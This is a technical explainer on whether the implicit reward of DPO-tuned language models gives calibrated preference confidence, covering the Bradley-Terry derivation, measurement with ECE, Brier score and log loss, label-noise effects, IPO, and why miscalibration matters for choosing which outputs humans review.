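# Calibration of implicit reward models and why it matters for oversight

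## What is an implicit reward model, and when is it calibrated?

A large language model first learns to predict text, and developers then train it further so that people like its answers. Much of this later training uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a label marking the preferred answer. The label can come from a paid annotator, a user, or another language model acting as a judge.

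In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use pairs of answers, with one marked as preferred, to train an explicit reward model, a separate network that scores an answer to a prompt. They then tune the language model toward answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that drops the separate network and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

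The tuned model then doubles as a reward model. The probability it gives to an answer, divided by the probability the starting model gave to the same answer, shows how far tuning pushed that answer up or down. The implicit reward is the logarithm of this ratio, times a constant. The difference between the implicit rewards of two answers converts into a probability that people prefer one to the other. Anyone who uses that probability to pick answers or assign reviewers needs to know whether it is accurate. If it is, people choose the favoured answer in 70% of the pairs where the probability is 0.7.

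### From pairwise choices to rewards

The link between rewards and probabilities comes from a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Chess ratings rest on the same formula in other units. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y) and sets

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

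where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Solving for the rewards shows that r(x, A) − r(x, B) equals the log-odds, the logarithm of P/(1 − P). So rewards in this model have a unit. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% prefer A, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

The model assumes that the log-odds of preference add up, so if they are 1 for A over B and 1 for B over C, they must be 2 for A over C. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, no set of rewards fits.

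RLHF uses the formula to fit the explicit reward model, by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs. It then tunes the language model π to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference model, the frozen model from which preference tuning starts. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that π generates, and the coefficient β controls how strongly moving away from the reference is penalized. The penalty keeps the tuned model's answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops them from collapsing onto a few high-scoring ones.

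### Deriving the DPO loss

For a single prompt, the objective is the average, over answers from π, of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β.

Now define a new distribution,

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π_opt, the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best tuned model is therefore π_opt itself: the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled.

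Nobody can compute Z(x), which runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues get around it by solving the same equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels, and what remains contains nothing but probabilities that the two language models can report. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π_opt and fitting it by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

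−log σ(r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)), with r̂(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

This loss is the same as the one used to train the explicit reward model, but with a different formula for the reward. Here r̂ is the implicit reward, r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B) is the margin, and σ(margin) is the preference confidence.

The derivation makes preference confidence equal to the true preference rate only if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data cover the relevant comparisons, training reaches the minimum, and the network can represent π_opt. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a toy example in which the last condition fails. Three answers have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single adjustable number, which raises the first answer's score exactly as much as it lowers the second's. If almost all the training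 pairs compare the first answer with the third, training fits the reward gap of 1 between them, which forces the second answer's score to 2 below the first's. The model then predicts that people prefer the first answer to the second with probability 0.88, when the true rate is 0.27.

The reversal happens with unlimited, clean data. Real networks have billions of parameters, so we can't infer from the toy case how large the effect is in practice. But the case shows that an implicit reward can depend on how often each comparison appears in the training set, and weighting the loss in effect changes that frequency.

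### The constant that depends on the prompt

An implicit reward matches the underlying reward only up to β log Z(x), a constant that differs from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by such a constant produce the same preference probabilities and the same optimal model. In each family of equivalent rewards, exactly one member has the form of a log-ratio times β, namely the one for which the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all answers y equals one. This normalisation sets the zero point of the implicit reward, so the zero point does not depend directly on an answer's quality.

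For example, suppose β = 1 and there are two prompts, each with two possible answers that the reference model gives with probability one half. Suppose also that an examiner scores all four answers on one scale, giving 5 and 5 on the first prompt and 0 and −5 on the second. After ideal tuning, the implicit rewards are 0 and 0 on the first prompt, and 0.69 and −4.31 on the second. The answer the examiner scored 0 gets a higher implicit reward than the two answers scored 5, because the other answer to its prompt was worse.

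The gap within the second prompt is still 5, as it should be. So ranking answers to different prompts by implicit reward makes no sense. But margins can be compared across prompts, since each margin is a log-odds.

### Seventy people out of a hundred

Show 100 people a prompt with answers A and B, and let 70 of them choose A. Taking those 100 as representative, the preference rate η is 0.7, and the calibrated margin is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 (0.847 before rounding). At β = 0.1, the default in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the two log-ratios must differ by 8.47. The following log-probabilities would do it:

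| Answer | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, tuned model | Log-ratio | Implicit reward (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −120.00 | −117.00 | +3.00 | +0.300 |
| B | −118.00 | −123.47 | −5.47 | −0.547 |

The margin is 0.300 + 0.547 = 0.847, and σ(0.847) = 0.70.

Tuning has raised the odds of A against B by a factor of about 4,800 to represent a 70 to 30 preference for A. The change per token (the word pieces a model writes) is small. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so over 100 tokens the log odds shift by an average of less than 0.1 per token. The tuned model now generates A about 650 times as often as B. These generation odds are easy to confuse with the model's preference confidence, which is 0.70.

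The margin would still be 0.85 if the tuned model's log-probabilities were −124.00 for A and −130.47 for B. Both answers would then have lost probability, with implicit rewards of −0.40 and −1.25.

β is as much a part of the reward model as the network's weights are. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that the loss depends on β and the difference of log-ratios only through their product. In that product, β acts as an inverse noise scale, so a smaller β fits noisier annotators. For the difference of 8.47 above, β = 0.05 gives a confidence of 0.60 and β = 0.5 gives 0.99, though both favour the same answer.

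β also affects how far training gets, because the size of each update is proportional to it. When Kruzhilov tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by plain gradient descent with a very small β, the model hardly left its reference. In that state every margin sits near zero and every confidence near 0.5, whatever people think of the answers.

### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibrated" for at least three different properties. Here, the word without a qualifier means that among pairs to which the model gives confidence p, people prefer the first answer in a fraction p of cases. Expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch. This kind of calibration is a property of groups of pairs, so a group at confidence 0.7 can pass even if it mixes pairs whose true rates are 0.5 and 0.9. The margin of 0.85 in the 70-of-100 example meets a stricter standard, because it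 gives the right confidence for that one pair.

Calibration can also refer to the absolute values of rewards. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) calls an implicit reward "scale calibrated" when the log-ratio of each answer equals its true reward divided by β, and adds a loss term that pushes the log-ratio toward that value. The term is meant to correct a problem seen in an ordinary DPO run on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, where the implicit reward of the preferred answers fell below zero while the margin over the rejected ones kept growing.

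If choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a scale-calibrated reward also has accurate preference confidence, because correct values have correct differences. But a reward can have accurate preference confidence without being scale-calibrated. The two sets of log-probabilities for the 70-of-100 pair give the same accurate confidence, and at most one of them can be on the right scale. Because of the normalisation, an implicit reward can equal a given true reward on every possible answer only if the true reward has its zero in the right place.

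Outside preference tuning, the most familiar kind of calibration concerns a model's confidence that its own answer is correct. A model that attaches 0.9 to its answers on a geography quiz is calibrated in this sense if nine in ten of those answers are right. Xiao and colleagues distinguish this line of work from their own, and it should also be distinguished from work on preference confidence. If two answers are both false but 70 in 100 people prefer the more fluent one, a preference confidence of 0.7 in that answer is perfectly calibrated, but it does not mean the answer has a 70% chance of being true.

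### Calibration and ranking accuracy

Most evaluations of reward models report ranking accuracy. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define it as the share of unseen preference pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward, with ties counting half. Only the sign of the margin enters, so a model can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the margins of one model equal the true log-odds, and those of another are five times as large:

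| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | Confidence, correct margins | Confidence, margins five times too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.90 | over 0.99 |

Both models choose the majority's preference on every pair. When tested against single judgements drawn from the same people, both are right about 72% of the time, the highest accuracy possible on these pairs. The first model's average confidence is also 72%, while the second's is 91%, a difference that accuracy scores don't measure.

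A model can also be calibrated without being able to rank answers. For example, a model that outputs 0.5 for every pair is calibrated if the two answers appear in random order.

A model can also rank pairs in the wrong order of confidence, an error that multiplying margins does not produce. For example, it could give 0.90 to the 55% pair and 0.55 to the 90% pair. It would still favour the majority's choice in both, but anyone looking for the most contested pair would pick the wrong one.

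Most of what is known about implicit rewards concerns ranking accuracy, and it gives some reason not to assume that findings about explicit reward models carry over. The two types can share data, loss and starting network, but they compute scores differently. An explicit model applies a linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while an implicit one adds up log-probabilities token by token. Razin and colleagues trained both types from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit ones did worse on ordinary test pairs and on paraphrased or translated answers, but about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Their theory and experiments support the explanation that implicit rewards depend more on surface wording. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show which type has better-calibrated confidence.

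### Who uses implicit rewards, and for what

The most direct use of implicit rewards is to produce more training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, sampled several answers per prompt from a DPO-tuned model, ranked them by implicit reward, and used the best and worst as a new preference pair for another round of DPO. No person or outside model labelled the new pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose by 8.0 points for one starting model and 9.4 for another. Under the raw scores, the answers ranked best were on average 1,031 characters longer than those ranked worst, so the method subtracts a penalty for each character to remove this length gap.

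DPO and its relatives are still common in open models released in 2026. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists DPO as one of the three usual components of post-training, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), from a Swiss public project, reports training both its 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models with online DPO at β = 0.1. In online DPO, the current model generates new answers and a judge picks the pair. The 70-billion-parameter model first had a round of DPO on a fixed dataset. Because the judge was another language model, the implicit reward from the online stage reflects the judge's preferences, and reflects people's preferences only as far as the judge agrees with them.

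Mistral's report *Ministral 3* (2026) describes online DPO for both the instruction-following and the reasoning versions of its models. A separate reward model estimates the probability that each of two answers is the better one, and the loss uses this probability instead of a yes-or-no label. Mistral calibrates these probabilities by adjusting the reward model's temperature, a number that divides its raw scores. Proprietary models are harder to inspect, but at least some can be tuned with DPO. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used OpenAI's DPO service to tune gpt-4.1-mini, with β between 0.05 and 2.

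Computing an implicit reward requires both the tuned model and its reference, and some developers publish both. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, lists public checkpoints from before and after the DPO stage for OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. Outsiders can therefore test whether these models' implicit rewards are calibrated.

Three uses of such a score matter for oversight. The first is best-of-n selection, in which a system samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Rafailov and colleagues ran it as a baseline with an explicit reward model and up to 128 answers per prompt. It matters because users see only the selected answer, and choosing the highest-scoring answer from a large sample favours answers whose reward is too high.

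In rejection sampling, a system either keeps an answer only if its reward score passes a fixed threshold, or keeps it with a probability computed from that score. Developers train the next model on the answers that were kept, so a fault in the score carries over into that model. The discarded answers are usually unavailable for inspection.

The third use is choosing which cases a person should review. Reviewers have time for only a small share of a model's output, so a natural policy is to send them the pairs with preference confidence closest to 0.5. This policy assumes that high confidence means people would mostly agree. If reviewers see every pair with confidence below 0.8, they will see the 70-of-100 pair when its confidence is calibrated at 0.70. Margins five times too large would raise that confidence to 0.99, and the pair would not be reviewed.

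## How is the calibration of an implicit reward measured?

An evaluator starts with preference pairs held out from training and computes the log-probability of each answer under both the tuned model and the reference model. Those four numbers and β give the margin, and then the preference confidence. The evaluator sorts the pairs into bins by confidence (0.5 to 0.6, 0.6 to 0.7 and so on) and counts how often people preferred the first answer in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that frequency against the bin's average confidence. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise.

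### Scoring the pairs

An implicit reward has to be computed from its parts, whereas an explicit reward model outputs its score directly. Some mistakes in that computation don't affect ranking accuracy, and the clearest case is using the wrong β. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating the uncertainty of reward models, chose β = 0.01 for its DPO models. An evaluator who assumed the common default of 0.1 would multiply the models' margins by ten, turning a confidence of 0.70 into 0.9998.

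The evaluator also needs the exact reference model used in training. *Dr. SoW* (2024), a paper on labelling preference data with log-ratios, notes that this is typically a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If the evaluator uses the pretrained model instead, the score also includes the changes made by supervised fine-tuning.

Answer length affects confidence because a log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose two answers have equal length and their log-ratios differ by 0.04 per token. At β = 0.1, the margin is 0.4 for answers of 100 tokens and 1.6 for answers of 400 tokens, which gives confidences of 0.60 and 0.83. The higher confidence may be right if people find the longer pair easier to judge, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Separate reliability diagrams for short and long answers are therefore useful. Some variants of DPO divide each log-ratio by the number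 of tokens. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that these variants need their own coefficient, because β then multiplies a quantity per token instead of per answer.

Smaller details also change the sums. *RewardUQ* drops pairs longer than 2,048 tokens, because cutting an answer short would add noise. The evaluator should count the end-of-answer token if training counted it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, should normally be off. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) warn in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* that log-probabilities are not reproducible while it is on. A result applies only to the checkpoint tested, because the margins grow in scale as the tuned model sharpens, as Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) note in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference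 Optimization*.

### Why each pair should appear in both orders

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes an error that can arise because preference datasets usually store the chosen answer before the rejected one. Suppose an evaluator keeps that order and computes the model's confidence that the first answer wins. A confidence above 0.5 means the model favoured the chosen answer, so the pair counts as correct by definition, and any pair below 0.5 counts as wrong. Only confidences of exactly 0 or 1 can match those outcomes.

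A perfectly calibrated model can get an ECE of 0.30 if the labelled winner is always listed first. Suppose 100 different pairs each split people 70 to 30, and one person labels each pair. The model correctly gives the majority's favourite 0.70 every time. About 70 of the labels will side with the majority. With the labelled winner listed first, those pairs have a confidence of 0.70 and all count as correct, while the other 30 or so have a confidence of 0.30 and all count as wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is therefore 0.30 in both bins.

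To fix this, Shen and colleagues propose entering every pair twice, once as (chosen, rejected) with outcome 1 and once as (rejected, chosen) with outcome 0. The bin at 0.70 then holds the 70 pairs in which the majority's favourite won and the swapped copies of the 30 in which it lost. The first answer wins in 70 of these 100 entries, and the ECE is zero.

An evaluator can instead take the larger of the two confidences for each pair and check how often the favoured answer won. This gives the same overall ECE as entering both orders, but the diagram covers only the range from 0.5 to 1. Luo and colleagues set the order by hashing the text of the answers, so that it does not depend on the label. Entering both orders makes the result independent of any particular ordering, but it adds no evidence, so error bars should still reflect the original number of pairs.

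*RewardUQ* also uses both orders, so the resulting diagram is symmetric about its centre. According to the paper, an overconfident model produces a line flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident one produces an S-shaped curve.

### Expected calibration error on three bins

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 held-out pairs and lists the answer that the model favours first:

| Confidence bin | Pairs | Average confidence | Favoured answer won | Gap | Share of pairs × gap |
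|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.67 | 500 | 0.58 | 275 (0.55) | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.67–0.83 | 300 | 0.74 | 201 (0.67) | 0.07 | 0.021 |
| 0.83–1.00 | 200 | 0.92 | 154 (0.77) | 0.15 | 0.030 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.066. Adding the swapped copies would create three mirror-image bins with the same gaps and leave the total unchanged.

The average doesn't show where the error is. Half the pairs are in the lowest bin, where the model is nearly right, and the gap is largest among the pairs where it is most confident. Some evaluators therefore also report an average that counts every bin equally, as *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) does for models that score partial reasoning. In this example, that average would be 0.083. The difference between the two averages matters for best-of-n selection, which depends on the extreme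 scores.

Sampling noise also inflates ECE, because the formula adds up absolute gaps, so chance gaps never cancel. With 200 pairs in the top bin, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 0.03, so a gap of 0.15 is too large to be noise. With 20 pairs, the standard error would be about 0.09, and even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show a gap of about 0.07. Wider bins reduce this noise, but errors in opposite directions within a bin can then cancel.

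### What the Brier score and log loss add

Shen and colleagues acknowledge a more basic weakness of ECE. When each pair appears in both orders, a model that always outputs 0.5 gets a perfect score of zero, even though its output is uninformative.

The Brier score and log loss avoid this by scoring each pair separately. If p is the confidence and y is 1 when the first answer won and 0 otherwise, the Brier score is the average of (p − y)². Log loss averages −log p for pairs where the first answer won and −log(1 − p) for pairs where it lost. Both are proper losses, so for a pair with preference rate η the expected score is lowest at p = η. Both also give the same value whichever answer comes first, so the winner-first trap doesn't affect them.

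The following table scores three models on the pairs with preference rates of 55%, 70% and 90% from the previous section, with each pair in its own bin and enough judgements to remove sampling noise:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct margins | 72% | 0 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Margins five times too large | 72% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Always 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

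Both proper losses distinguish the model with correct margins from the one that always outputs 0.5, but ECE cannot. The overconfident model does better than the constant 0.5 model on the Brier score but much worse on log loss, because the Brier penalty for a single prediction is at most 1, whereas the log loss penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the correct answer approaches 0. In *Judging with Confidence* (2025), language models trained as judges did better with a reward based on the Brier score than with one based on the logarithm, probably because the logarithm's heavy penalties for extreme errors made training unstable.

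For DPO, log loss needs no separate calculation, because the ordinary DPO loss on held-out pairs, −log σ(margin), is exactly the log loss of the preference confidence. A value above 0.69 means that the confidences predict the labels worse than a constant confidence of 50% would, even if the accuracy is high.

However, neither score measures calibration alone. In the table, even correct margins give a Brier score of 0.18, because people disagree about these pairs. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) notes that the Brier score usually stays above zero even under perfect calibration. A model can therefore score worse on one dataset than on another only because the first dataset's labellers disagreed more. Reporting ECE with one proper loss addresses most of these problems.

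### Which outcome should the confidence match?

All of these measures compare the model's probabilities with an outcome, and the choice of outcome can change how well calibrated the same model appears. Suppose that, for each pair in a large set, the model gives a probability of 0.70 to the answer that 70 of 100 people prefer.

If the outcome is one randomly chosen person's label per pair, the favoured answer wins 70% of the time and the model is calibrated. One label gives almost no information about a single pair, but the frequencies are accurate over many pairs. Similarly, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* that one random annotation per example worked as well as the full distribution of annotations for correcting classifiers.

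If several people judge each pair, the evaluator can compare the vote share with the model's confidence for each pair. This can expose errors that cancel out when pairs are averaged within a bin. But vote shares are noisy when there are few voters. If the true rate is 0.70, the standard error of the vote share is 0.20 with five voters and 0.05 with a hundred.

Many datasets keep only the majority's choice. A majority of five would choose the favoured answer in 84% of these pairs, and a majority of 100 in almost all of them. Measured against these majority labels, the same model appears underconfident by 0.14 or 0.30, respectively. Tao and colleagues show that correcting this apparent underconfidence can worsen calibration to individual annotators. They trained a small classifier on artificial data in which annotators split 70 to 30 on one cluster of examples, then rescaled its confidence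 to match the majority labels. ECE against the majority labels fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while ECE against individual annotators rose from 6.26% to 9.64%.

Benchmarks with clear-cut labels make the same problem worse. RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, includes pairs such as a correct and a faulty solution to a problem. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) measured ECE on it against labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. Suppose a model's confidence of 0.70 in A accurately predicts people's choices in our pairs. If A is correct in every pair, the model looks underconfident by 0.30, because its confidence is compared with a frequency of 1.00. It looks overconfident by 0.70 if B is always correct and people favour A because it is fluent.

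The size of this effect depends on how much people disagree. Shen and colleagues cite a 73% agreement rate between annotators on general instruction tasks. If annotators were split equally on every pair, that rate would mean about 84% preferred one response and 16% the other, so the average confidence of a model calibrated to people would be no more than about 0.84. A model with an average confidence of 0.95 and 95% accuracy on a clear-cut benchmark could still be overconfident on pairs where people ordinarily disagree.

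Measured calibration also depends on who supplied the labels. If half of the annotators prefer A at a rate of 0.9 and the other half at a rate of 0.5, a confidence of 0.70 in A is right for the whole group but off by 0.20 for each half. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) therefore tests calibration separately for groups of annotations that reflect different values. When a language model supplied the labels, the result measures calibration to that model's judgments.

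### Why damaged labels can lower the error

An experiment by Shen and colleagues shows how easily ECE can mislead. They trained explicit reward models on public preference datasets after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the pairs. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels lowered ECE on RewardBench from 0.183 to 0.086. Accuracy changed much less, and the model kept 93.6% of its peak accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

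The damaged labels gave the model no extra information. Flipping 30% of them turns a preference rate η into 0.7η + 0.3(1 − η), or 0.3 + 0.4η. A rate of 0.70 becomes 0.58, and a unanimous preference becomes 0.70. The response that the majority prefers still wins more often in every pair, so the ranking is largely preserved, but a model that fits these labels has much smaller margins. Shen and colleagues observed confidences moving closer to 0.5 as the noise increased.

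Smaller margins reduce ECE if the original model was overconfident, as this one evidently was, because the error introduced by flipping labels partly offsets the overconfidence. On data where the original model was calibrated, the same flipping would have made it underconfident, with a confidence of 0.70 on pairs that everyone agrees on. If half the labels were flipped, they would contain no information, every confidence would be near 0.5, and ECE computed on pairs in both orders would be close to zero. Dividing the original model's margins by a constant also shrinks them, without corrupting any labels.

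The experiment tested explicit reward models. The arithmetic of flipped labels also applies to DPO because the loss is the same, but whether an implicit reward would show a similar drop depends on how overconfident it was at the start.

### Measurements on DPO margins

Very few studies from 2025 and 2026 report ECE, Brier scores or reliability diagrams for DPO margins. The most direct evidence is in *RewardUQ*, which trained DPO models of up to 4 billion parameters and tested their implicit rewards alongside three kinds of explicit reward model. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had an ECE below 0.10 on RewardBench. The smaller models' confidences clustered around 0.5, and those further from 0.5 were slightly too high.

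That is encouraging, but close to a best case. The study chose its training settings, including β, partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on UltraFeedback validation pairs, and few developers select DPO models that way. It also averaged each implicit reward over 20 random dropout masks, so the figures are not for a plain DPO model. RewardBench labels are clear-cut, so a low ECE there doesn't establish that the confidence matches the share of people who prefer an answer. For the same reasons, the comparison with Shen and colleagues' 0.183 is no evidence that implicit rewards are better calibrated than explicit ones.

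Other papers report calibration figures for DPO-trained models but measure something other than the implicit reward. *TUR-DPO* (2026) gives a Brier score of 0.198 for ordinary DPO, but computes it from the confidence of verifiers and judges. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds that DPO made a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's confidence in its own answers less accurate, but this does not show how well the model's implicit reward margins predict preferences.

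Even figures for explicit reward models need to be checked for adjustments made before the measurement. *WildReward* (2026) reports an ECE of only 2.76%, but this was measured after fitting a rescaling of the score differences on half of the test data. The figure shows that the score differences can be turned into good probabilities, but it doesn't measure the calibration error of the raw differences.

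## Does preference tuning without weights give calibrated confidence?

In theory, plain DPO gives calibrated confidence. It weights every pair equally and minimises a proper loss, so with unlimited labels and a flexible enough model, its confidence that one answer is preferred to another equals the rate at which labellers prefer it. This may not hold in practice, because most pairs have only one label, all pairs share the network's parameters, and people apply the resulting reward to answers that training didn't cover. There are few direct measurements of calibration, so most of the case that DPO is miscalibrated rests on proofs and accuracy figures.

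### The best margin is the log-odds

Take one pair with preference rate η, and let m be the margin of its first answer over its second. A share η of the labels favours the first answer, so the average DPO loss is

L(m) = −η log σ(m) − (1 − η) log σ(−m).

Its derivative with respect to m simplifies to

L′(m) = σ(m) − η.

The derivative is negative when σ(m) is below η and positive when it is above, so the loss has a single minimum at σ(m) = η, where m = log(η/(1 − η)).

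If 70% of people prefer one response in a pair, the average loss is 0.61 when the model's confidence in that response is 0.70, 0.69 when it is 0.50, and 1.39 when it is 0.99. With enough labels, training therefore reduces an overconfident margin.

As with DPO, the result depends on choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model, data that cover the relevant comparisons, training that reaches the minimum, and a flexible enough network. It also needs enough labels per pair for the observed share to equal η, and those labels must come from the people whose preferences the confidence should match.

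### A single label looks unanimous

If a pair has only one label, the observed share is 1, regardless of which response people in general prefer. The loss for that pair, −log σ(m), falls as m increases and has no minimum at any finite margin. It is 0.049 at a margin of 3 (confidence 0.95) and 0.007 at a margin of 5 (confidence 0.993).

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early warning in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model puts an infinite reward gap between them, and the best tuned model gives the losing answer a probability of zero. This happens for any finite β, so the KL penalty does not keep the model near its reference on such pairs.

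Small samples of annotators are often unanimous, even though true unanimity may be rare. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that DPO becomes overconfident whenever all the annotators in the sample happen to agree. For pairs where 70% of people prefer the same response, five annotators would all agree about 17% of the time, and with only one annotator per pair, every sample is unanimous.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the case where no answer appears in more than one training pair and the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each answer. Every global minimum of the DPO loss then has infinite margins on all training pairs for any β above zero, although β can slow the approach to such a minimum. Fisch and colleagues argue that these assumptions are less artificial than they look, because typical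 datasets have one or a few labels per pair and the models have billions of parameters.

Suppose that 1,000 different pairs each split people 70 to 30, that each pair has one label, and that the model fits all of them, so its confidence in every labelled winner is close to 1. New people judging the same pairs would agree with the label 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, so the model's confidence is too high by about 0.42. In about 300 of the pairs, the model is nearly certain of the answer that most people reject. Shrinking all the margins by a common factor would lower its confidence on those pairs, but it would still rank the wrong answer higher.

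### What the squared loss of IPO changes

Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces the log loss with a squared one. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the loss for one pair as (margin − ½)². This loss penalises margins above ½, so the margin stays finite even when every label agrees. The survey also describes a synthetic experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it. The experiment involved choosing among a few fixed options, with no text.

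IPO's margins convert to probabilities differently from DPO's. When each pair has many labels and a share η of them prefer the first response, the expected loss at margin m is η(m − ½)² + (1 − η)(m + ½)², which is lowest at m = η − ½. If 70% of labels prefer the first response, the margin is 0.2. Adding ½ recovers the correct probability of 0.70, but DPO's logistic formula gives 0.55. An evaluator who applies that formula to an IPO model will find it underconfident even after ideal training.

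With one label per pair, the IPO margin goes to ½ on every pair the model can fit, whether 55% or 95% of people agree with the label. The squared loss keeps the margin from diverging, but it can't recover a preference rate that the data don't contain.

Fisch and colleagues found another oddity in IPO. When the data contain a preference for C over B and one for B over A, IPO sets the gap between C and A at twice its target for a single pair. Adding the consistent preference for C over A should increase the model's confidence, but it shrinks the gap by a third.

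Fisch and colleagues propose training the margin to match the reward gap from an explicit reward model, which is always finite. However, training an explicit model on the same single labels also pushes its margins to grow. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified model with fixed internal representations, that gradient descent drives the training loss to zero for both implicit and explicit rewards if some parameter setting ranks every training pair correctly. The loss approaches zero only as the margins grow without limit, so the divergence comes from the labels and the loss, and it affects both types of reward model. Fisch and colleagues see an advantage in explicit models because developers can regularise them more easily.

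### Why real margins stay finite

Training runs are finite, and the margin drifts more slowly as it grows. When a margin m is free to move, each step of gradient descent increases it by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(m), which shrinks roughly as e^(−m). The margin therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Reaching a margin of 6 (confidence 0.998) takes about 18 times as many steps as reaching 3 (confidence 0.95).

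Training for a single pass over the data probably protects calibration more. During the first pass, every pair is new to the model, so its label is a fresh draw from people's preferences and the gradient is right on average. If the network represents thousands of pairs similarly and 70% of their labels point one way, the shared parameters bring its confidence on those pairs close to 0.70, even though each pair has only one label. From the second pass on, the network can also lower the loss by memorising individual labels.

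The published comparisons differ a lot in how much data they used and how many times they trained on it. Huang and colleagues trained their DPO models for one pass over about 93,000 pairs, while Razin and colleagues made five passes over 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. By the end, the models of Razin and colleagues ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly and had a training loss below 0.04, which implies an average confidence above 0.96 in the labelled winner. At their β of 0.01, a confidence of 0.96 requires the log-ratios of the winner and the loser to differ by about 320.

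A developer can stop training when the loss on held-out pairs stops falling. This rule is sensible for calibration because that loss scores the preference confidence directly. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, call the rule unreliable because the held-out loss is only loosely related to the quality of the model's answers. Both views can be right, so a developer who chooses a checkpoint for its answers may well get one whose confidence is poorly calibrated.

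Early stopping also can't give every pair the correct margin. A margin that grows from zero toward infinity passes the correct value at some point in training, but that point differs from pair to pair. When each pair has only one label, the margin's growth rate depends on the wording of the answers and on how much the pair resembles others, so the margins don't match the true log-odds. Fisch and colleagues describe a related trade-off in a toy model that only counts words. In that model, DPO lowers the probability of the preferred answer fastest when the two answers are similar, so stopping early enough to protect those pairs leaves pairs with more distinct answers underfitted.

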